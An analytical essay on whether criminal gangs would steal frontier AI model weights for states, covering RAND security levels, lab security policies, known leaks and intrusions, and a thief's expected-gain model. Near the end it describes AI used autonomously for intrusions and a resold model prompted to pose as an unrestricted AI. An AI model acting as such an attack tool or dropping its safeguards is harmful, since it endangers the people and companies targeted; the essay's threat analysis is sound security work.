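Other recent work focuses on the top of the scale. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a data centre design that could protect trained models from the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest level into requirements for data centres. Neither the design nor the draft standard protects any weights until someone builds to it, but a company that achieved SL5 would not need to worry much about whether a gang had a state behind it, since each of RAND's levels includes the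 abilities of all the levels below.

AI may also be making the levels less useful. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly powerful. Anthropic says in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that AI has already "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that separated state-sponsored operations from individuals. It bases this on misuse of its own models that it detected between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic can see what people asked its models to do, but the cases it detects are a selected sample, and a company that sells AI has some reason to regard AI as transformative.

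If Anthropic is even partly right, RAND's figures for staff and budgets are out of date. RAND's definition of an OC4 operation still partly works, because it describes an effort comparable to 100 people working for a year, and ten people with good AI tools might manage that. But AI cannot give a gang legal cover or a wiretap on a telephone network. As the difference in skill between gangs and states shrinks, these may become the main things a state has to offer.

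### Anthropic's 2025 list of attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which set out the company's safety commitments at the time, is unusually explicit about whether a criminal group acting for a state counts as a criminal or a state actor.

The policy defined a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic first applied them to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They were meant to protect weights from criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, and state-sponsored programmes that used broad, untargeted methods.

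When Anthropic set out which attackers ASL-3 should stop, it excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. It also excluded roughly ten non-state groups that had a state's support, or resources to match a state's, and could develop new attacks using zero-day exploits. It therefore treated a very capable criminal group with state backing much like the state itself.

ASL-3 was meant to stop less capable hackers even when they worked for a state. A hired hacker like Baratov, who sent fake sign-in pages, would have been in scope whoever was paying him. The scope is less clear for a mediocre gang that received a zero-day exploit from an intelligence service. Read literally, ASL-3 should have stopped such a gang despite its state backing, because it could not have developed the attack itself. But the exploit would have been one of the tools that ASL-3 was not designed to withstand.

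Another gap was that Anthropic's May 2025 revision excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who had continuing access to systems that handle weights or could request temporary access. Previously, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The revision therefore covered criminal groups that hacked their way to the weights, but not the employees those groups would most want to bribe.

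Anthropic's stated reason for excluding states was that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not that they were too hard to stop. ASL-3 was a response to models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but a serious state programme already has experts.

That reasoning is sensible as long as whoever steals the weights also uses them, but in a handoff the thief passes them to someone else. If a state-backed gang stole the weights for an intelligence service, the service might gain little, but the gang could keep a copy and sell it to the people ASL-3 was meant to stop. Anthropic might reply that a few extra copies matter less than a way around its public models' safeguards that thousands of people could use. It gave a similar reason for excluding sophisticated insiders. That reply is weaker if the gang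 posts the weights online, because many people could then download them.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

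Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains three thresholds that involve the theft of weights.

| What the model can do | Whom the industry should stop | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams, including opportunistic thieves | Maintain or improve ASL-3 |
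| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types of these weapons | Well-resourced groups; security roughly at SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Everyone, including teams backed by leading states; security roughly at SL4 | Ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, with no guarantee |

The last row clearly covers a criminal group working for a state. But it is a recommendation, whereas in 2025 Anthropic had said it would require protection against state-level thieves for its own models once they could dramatically speed up AI development.

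The recommendation also doesn't quite fit RAND's scale. SL4 is meant to withstand a state's routine operations, but a model that could automate AI research would probably be a top priority for any state that wanted it. Anthropic does say the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers.

Anthropic's current models remain in the first row for weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the threshold for new types of weapon. Anthropic had recently changed that threshold from models that could "significantly help" to models that can "functionally substitute" for experts. Under the old wording, the recommendation for SL4 might already have applied.

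None of the thresholds concerns hacking, although that is the ability criminal gangs would find easiest to use. Anthropic still held back its model Mythos 5 because of its hacking skills. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the more widely released Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, with extra filters that block dangerous requests. Because those filters are separate programs, anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would get the model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

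### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has been less specific about attackers. In October 2023 it said that it was investing in protection against hackers and insiders, and that it shared the weights of its unreleased or proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework lists types of security control for its more dangerous models but does not rank attackers.

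The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend security levels based on RAND's. A company that uses RAND's scale also adopts its treatment of state-backed criminals, which depends on their resources and omits small favours.

An outsider cannot directly compare the three companies' promises because Anthropic listed the groups it meant to stop and those it did not, Google DeepMind referred to a scale, and OpenAI described its methods. Only Anthropic's 2025 list lets a reader determine whether the promise covers a state-backed gang.

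### Weights that leaked to everyone

RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. This does not help settle whether criminals would pass such weights to a state.

In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. People outside both companies already had copies, so neither leak required a break-in at the company.

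Any intelligence service could have downloaded both models without a handoff. The leaks also show that stolen weights can quickly lose their resale value once anyone can download them for free.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and so did not take any weights.

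OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They told staff about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI.

No evidence has emerged that a state received what he took, but the company's belief is weak evidence that none did. OpenAI has not published its reasons, and a hacker with no known ties to a state at the time of a break-in could still look for a buyer afterwards, as Wagenius apparently did. The OpenAI hacker also stole design knowledge of the kind that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which a thief can pass on in a conversation without moving large files.

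### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google used to train and run large AI models, but did not include any model weights. While still employed at Google, he was working with one Chinese technology company and founding another.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and intended to help organisations controlled by the Chinese state.

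To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit, but not that the government received anything. The public account of the case is also about Ding's plans, so the case is stronger evidence of motive than of delivery.

Ding was also an insider, not a criminal hacker. His case resembles that of Williams, the defence executive who sold his employer's hacking tools, except that a broker paid Williams. RAND would put both men in OC3, the same category as ransomware gangs, regardless of their foreign connections.

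### Contractors and suppliers

In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that people were using its models without permission. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model over the internet. The Next Web reports that the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They could use it for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

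Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not take weights or customer data or get into the company's main networks, and there is no sign that a state was involved. Anthropic could cut them off because they had only access and no data.

In a related but much larger failure from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated or tested Anthropic's models through outside vendors could use them without the biological filters. Anthropic thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got hired at one of those vendors. It later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

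RAND gave criminals at most a 20% chance of getting an agent hired. That estimate can be consistent with the Anthropic episode, because RAND was considering jobs that would bring someone closer to the weights, while Anthropic's contractors could only talk to the models. But the episode suggests that suppliers may be easier to infiltrate than the companies they serve. If criminals and intelligence services can get access to an unrestricted model by applying for a job, they also have less reason to steal the weights.

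Criminals have also stolen data about some of OpenAI's business customers from Mixpanel, a supplier that analyses how people use websites. OpenAI disclosed the theft in November 2025. The data included names and email addresses but not conversations, passwords or weights, and OpenAI did not report that a state had received it.

### No known handoff of frontier weights

As of 7 October 2026, no public case shows criminals passing the weights of a frontier model to a state.

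| Incident | Who took it | What they took | Weights? | Received by a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023, and Mistral, 2024 | People outside the companies who had been given access | Whole models | Yes | Anyone could download them |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | A hacker, reportedly a private individual | Details of AI designs | No | No evidence |
| Google, 2022–23 | Linwei Ding, an employee | Files on chips and software | No | Intended, but delivery not shown |
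| Mixpanel, 2025 | An unidentified attacker | Customers' names and email addresses | No | No evidence |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Contractors at suppliers | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | No | No evidence |

In the two cases that involved weights, someone gave them away. The only person in the table whom a court has linked to a foreign state's interests was an employee. Neither pattern resembles a gang breaking in and then looking for a government buyer, but five cases are too few to show much about what such a gang would do.

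An undiscovered theft is possible. RAND notes that hackers working for states often go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Weights should be harder to steal unnoticed than emails, because the files for a leading model run to terabytes and a company can watch for transfers of that size. But a company that notices a theft may not announce it. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion private for more than a year, until a newspaper reported it.

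The record is also short. Suppose that five companies have each guarded frontier weights for four years, and that no theft by criminals has become public. Even if every theft would become public, 20 company-years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk of up to about 14% for each company. If only half of thefts became public, the risk could be as high as 28%.

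## Contractor, reseller or end user: who would profit from stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from people who already had copies. Predictions of what criminals would do with frontier weights therefore rely on analogies with mailboxes, exploits and source code, and on reasoning about incentives.

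A criminal group could steal weights for a state that hired it (a contractor), steal them first and then look for a state buyer (a reseller), or run the model itself (an end user). Contracting looks the most profitable, mainly because a contractor has a buyer and some protection before it starts. But a high enough price would make resale more attractive, and a state may have better options than hiring criminals.

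### Stealing to order

A contractor's work starts when an intelligence officer names a target company and promises the hackers money or protection. The hackers then have to break in, reach the weights, copy terabytes of files before anyone stops the transfer, and hand the files over. The officer can check the delivery by running the model.

The break-in is the step most likely to fail, and someone has to pay for failed attempts. Baratov and i-Soon charged only for mailboxes they opened, which works when an attempt costs little. An attack on an AI company might take a skilled team several months, and few groups would fund that work for a payment they would probably never receive, so the state would have to pay something in advance. It would then struggle to tell whether a group that failed had made a serious attempt or had taken the money and done very little.

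A contractor also faces risks after delivery. The officer may refuse to pay, and the group would know a secret that the state badly wants to keep. Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, that a country would suffer diplomatically if the world learned it had stolen a frontier model from the United States. The state might therefore never let the hackers travel or retire.

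Belan is the closest precedent for a state protecting a hacker, and i-Soon for a state placing orders with one. But Belan's theft mostly gave the FSB a way to read people's email, and i-Soon sold mailboxes. These cases show that states make such arrangements with hackers, but the claim that they would do so for AI weights is only an inference.

### Looking for a buyer afterwards

A reseller has to carry out the same break-in, then find a buyer, prove that the weights are real, and get paid without being cheated or arrested. Wagenius seems to have got no further than exchanging emails with a supposed buyer.

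The closest precedent at an AI company involves source code. In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP spread malware through software packages that programmers download and broke into a system Mistral used to manage code. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group then advertised 5 gigabytes of internal code for no more than $25,000. Mistral said the hackers had not reached its core code, its users' data or its research systems.

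TeamPCP threatened to publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week, according to TechRadar's *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*. On 16 September a new forum account called mrwho offered what it said was Mistral's full source code and claimed the company had been hacked again. Mistral found no evidence of a second breach. At least four of the code collections on offer had the same names as ones in the May listing, so mrwho may have been reselling the old files, acting for someone else or running a scam. Files dated after 12 May would support the claim of a second breach, but a buyer would have to pay before checking for them.

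A threat to publish stolen files may frighten the victim into paying, but it is a poor way to attract a spy agency as a buyer. An agency that only wants the files can wait for them to be published and download them. An agency that wants to be the only buyer has little reason to trust a seller who has just threatened to give them away.

Weights are easier to check than code in one respect, because a buyer can ask the model questions. But a fraudster could secretly pass the questions to the developer's public service and send back the answers. Sellers already pass off one model as another. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes research into supposed "hacker AI" services on criminal markets. Code leaked from one service, which about 200 people had paid for, showed an ordinary, freely available Mistral model with instructions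 to pose as an AI without restrictions.

A state would be harder to fool than those customers and could ask for part of the file. If the developer had never released the model, a fraudster would have no public service to copy, but the buyer would also have nothing to compare the answers with.

Nobody has published a price that a state paid for weights. The available figures differ enormously:

- TeamPCP asked for at most $25,000 for the Mistral code. The same group reportedly wanted upwards of $50,000 for about 3,800 internal code collections from GitHub, a code-hosting company, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*. These were asking prices, and neither listing offered weights.
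- Williams's exploits sold for at most 11% of what their theft cost his employer. At that rate, weights that cost $500 million to produce would sell for about $57 million.
- Banerjee guesses that other countries might pay more than $100 million, then gives three reasons to doubt it. Freely available models may be only a couple of months behind. A buyer could not make money by renting the model out, because the original company has more hardware and lower costs. And weights alone reveal little about how to build the next model.

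*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, supports the higher prices. It argues that weights are the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, and that a rival country could erase potentially years of technological advantage by stealing them. That gives a state good reason to want weights, but not necessarily to buy them from a stranger. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy, and those countries probably have some of the best hackers too. A rich state with large data centres but few skilled hackers might be a better customer, if the thief could identify it and work out whom to contact.

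### Running the model

An end user doesn't need a buyer, but does need suitable hardware, engineers who can run the model without its developer's help, and a use that available models don't serve. The computing can be affordable. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or under $5,000 for a billion. Finding a use is harder, because criminals can already get leading models cheaply. Google's researchers found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on underground markets at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes other criminals who find models that companies have left exposed on the internet and use them at the owners' expense. Stolen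 weights would also let criminals avoid the developer's filters and monitoring, which would matter most for a model too dangerous to release. An ordinary gang's usual alternative would be to demand money from the owner for keeping the weights private.

### A worked example

A group deciding whether to attempt the theft could compare the roles with a simple formula:

*Expected gain = (chance of theft × chance of payment × payment) − cost − (chance of arrest × loss if arrested)*

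The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works. Suppose any attempt costs the group $500,000 and has a 20% chance of getting the weights, and that the group considers arrest as bad as losing $10 million.

| | Contractor | Reseller | End user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of payment or profit after a successful theft | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Payment or profit | $5 million | $20 million | $2 million |
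| Extra cost after a successful theft | None | None | $500,000 for hardware and engineers |
| Chance of arrest | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Expected gain | +$0.2 million | −$1.1 million | −$0.9 million |

The contractor's expected payment is 20% × 90% × $5 million, or $900,000. Subtracting $500,000 for costs and $200,000 for the risk of arrest leaves an expected profit of $200,000. The reseller hopes to be paid four times as much as the contractor, but has an expected loss of over $1 million because it will probably never meet a genuine buyer and runs a much higher risk of arrest.

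The next table changes one assumption at a time. Figures are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Contractor | Reseller | End user | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 | Contractor |
| A buyer would pay the reseller $100 million | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | Reseller |
| A broker raises the reseller's chance of payment to 50% | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | Reseller |
| The end user could make $20 million | +0.2 | −1.1 | +0.9 | End user |
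| Everyone has only a 2% chance of arrest | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 | Contractor |
| The chance of theft is 5% | −0.5 | −1.4 | −1.0 | None of them |
| The state pays the contractor nothing | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 | None of them |

Resale becomes more profitable than contracting once the price passes $85 million or the chance of payment passes about 43%. A broker like Operation Zero, which published what it would pay for exploits, could realistically raise the chance of payment above that level. No comparable market for weights is publicly known.

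A gang that stays in Russia may have little to fear from American police, but it still needs a buyer to profit from reselling stolen weights.

The last row applies only if the group is free to refuse. If refusing the officer carried a 10% chance of arrest, it would have an expected cost of $1 million, and the group would do better to work for nothing. This may be the most realistic version of contracting in Russia, where officers have coerced hackers into working for them by threatening to prosecute them.

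Resale also looks better if the group already has the weights, perhaps found by luck while infecting thousands of programmers' computers. It has then already spent the money on the break-in, and a 10% chance of $20 million is worth $2 million. Even after subtracting $1 million for the full 10% risk of arrest, trying to sell has an expected gain of $1 million. Resale is therefore more plausible as an afterthought than as a plan, which fits Wagenius, who was extorting his victims when he wrote to his supposed buyer.

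In past cases, hackers who already had a customer got paid more reliably than those who didn't. This supports the general pattern in these assumptions, but not any particular number.

### How fast stolen weights lose value

A slow sale costs the reseller money, because newer models make the stolen one less valuable. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The computing power developers use to train their leading models has also grown about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase the effective computing power behind the best models more than tenfold a year.

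Developers also replace their own models quickly. Mythos Preview was one of Anthropic's most capable models in April 2026, and by August the company had Mythos 5.

These figures don't show what a buyer would pay for an older model, but they make a loss of value within months plausible. Suppose that weights worth $20 million lose half their value every eight months. After four months, roughly the time between the two Mistral listings, they would be worth about $14 million. If they lost half every three months instead, they would be worth about $8 million. At that faster rate, a reseller who needed $85 million after a four-month search would have to start with weights worth about $214 million. A contractor avoids most of this loss by delivering at once.

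Stolen weights keep some of their value after a better model appears. A model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so, although its weights become less useful to a thief once free models can do the same.

Banerjee thinks the best target would be an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. A country that was behind could use it to catch up, and would still benefit after the stolen model was out of date. This helps reconcile his doubts about price with the claim in *AI Security Priorities* that a thief could gain years. A country two years behind might gain about two years, while one two months behind would gain very little.

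### What a state could do without criminals

A state that wants frontier weights would compare criminals with its own hackers. RAND points out that an established hacking agency has already paid for most of its skills and tools, so one more operation costs it much less than developing them did. Criminals' low prices therefore matter less when a target is worth the agency's best people.

A clumsy attempt by criminals would also alert the company. Banerjee notes that attackers might get only one chance before it tightened its security, though he suspects they would get several. Even a gang that succeeded could keep a copy of the weights and sell it to the state's rivals.

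The defences at AI companies may also favour state hackers. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminals but not a determined state. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, saying the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former head of intelligence operations at the US National Security Agency, said the government should require them to do much more.

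If Rosen is right, a leading hacking power has little need for criminals to get the weights. But a company below the third level may not reliably stop a capable gang either, so a state with weaker hackers might find hired criminals good enough.

A state could also recruit an employee. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on the theft of design knowledge rated human intelligence methods, such as recruiting staff, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. Linwei Ding, the engineer who took Google's files, is a partial precedent. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that AI companies have been hiring former intelligence staff. This hiring shows that the companies take foreign spies seriously, but it doesn't show which methods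 those spies prefer.

The best-documented alternative to stealing weights is distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six Chinese companies had been copying American models this way since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies thought that the Chinese government probably knew.

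The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic separately attributed more than 151 million exchanges with its models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, one of the six. The traffic peaked at almost three million exchanges a day and came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and they concern companies improving their own products rather than an intelligence service collecting secrets.

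Distillation produces only an imitation, and it doesn't work on models that outsiders aren't allowed to use. The American agencies also advise companies to give suspected copiers worse answers. A state that can distil released models would therefore have most reason to steal the weights of unreleased ones. Developers presumably guard those most closely, so a criminal gang would find them hardest to steal.

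### Criminals who supply only a way in

Criminals could sell a state intelligence service a password or access to an infected computer inside an AI company, and the service's own hackers could then look for the weights. The criminals would never hold a copy and might never learn who had bought the access.

This has better precedent than hiring criminals to do the whole job. Turla used criminal infections this way in Ukraine, and the SVR probably did much the same with stolen passwords in Europe.

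Criminals already collect the kind of access that could be used to steal weights. TeamPCP's malware gathered passwords and keys from programmers, and the group's campaign spread to hundreds of software projects. According to Sophos, the group got into GitHub through one employee's computer. A group that steals passwords on this scale might have one from an AI company without realising its value to a state.

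Selling such a password can make sense even when stealing weights does not. Suppose a group has one left over from a mass infection, with a 50% chance of selling it for $50,000 and a one in 1,000 chance that the sale leads to arrest. If arrest again counts as a $10 million loss, the expected gain is $15,000. That is much less than the contractor's $200,000 in the first example, but the group doesn't have to spend $500,000 on an attempt that will probably fail.

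The state would still have to do the harder part of the job, since a programmer's password may not get it close to the weights. Other buyers may have the same password. An AI company's security staff might also notice the criminals and remove the spies along with them, which is the weakness Microsoft saw in Turla's approach.

| Route | What the state would get | Main drawback | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
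| Its own hackers | The weights, with no copy in criminal hands | Discovery could point directly to the state | Precedent for other secrets; reasoning for weights |
| An employee | Weights or design knowledge | Recruitment takes time and may fail | Precedent for chip and software files; reasoning for weights |
| Distillation | An imitation of a released model | It cannot reach unreleased models | Precedent, according to US agencies and Anthropic |
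| Criminals who steal the weights | The weights | They may fail noisily or keep a copy | Precedent for hiring hackers; reasoning for weights |
| Criminals who supply access | A starting point for its own hackers | Others may have it, and it may lead nowhere | Precedent for other targets; reasoning for weights |

### Hacking with AI

AI may reduce an intelligence agency's need for outside hackers by automating work it lacks the staff to do. Anthropic described a campaign against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear. The hackers used AI at nearly every stage, according to The Straits Times. They built a system that checked whether security software had detected their malware and, if so, rewrote the code until it went undetected.

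AI helps criminals too. Symantec, an American security company, set up a decoy AI service and captured the instructions for a criminal tool that uses hijacked models. Help Net Security reports that the instructions told the model to look for targets, break in and steal passwords for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy did not carry them out, so the episode shows what the criminals intended but not how well the tool worked.

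If such tools work, criminals will have more stolen access to sell and states will need fewer hired hackers. States would then use criminals less as contractors and more as suppliers of access. This prediction is based on reasoning, since no published case shows the change happening.

Banerjee thinks AI is very unlikely to enable much less capable attackers to steal frontier weights. Even if it did, he would worry less about them than about states. But the two dangers are partly connected, because a weak group that could never reach the weights itself might still sell a state a password that gives its hackers initial access.
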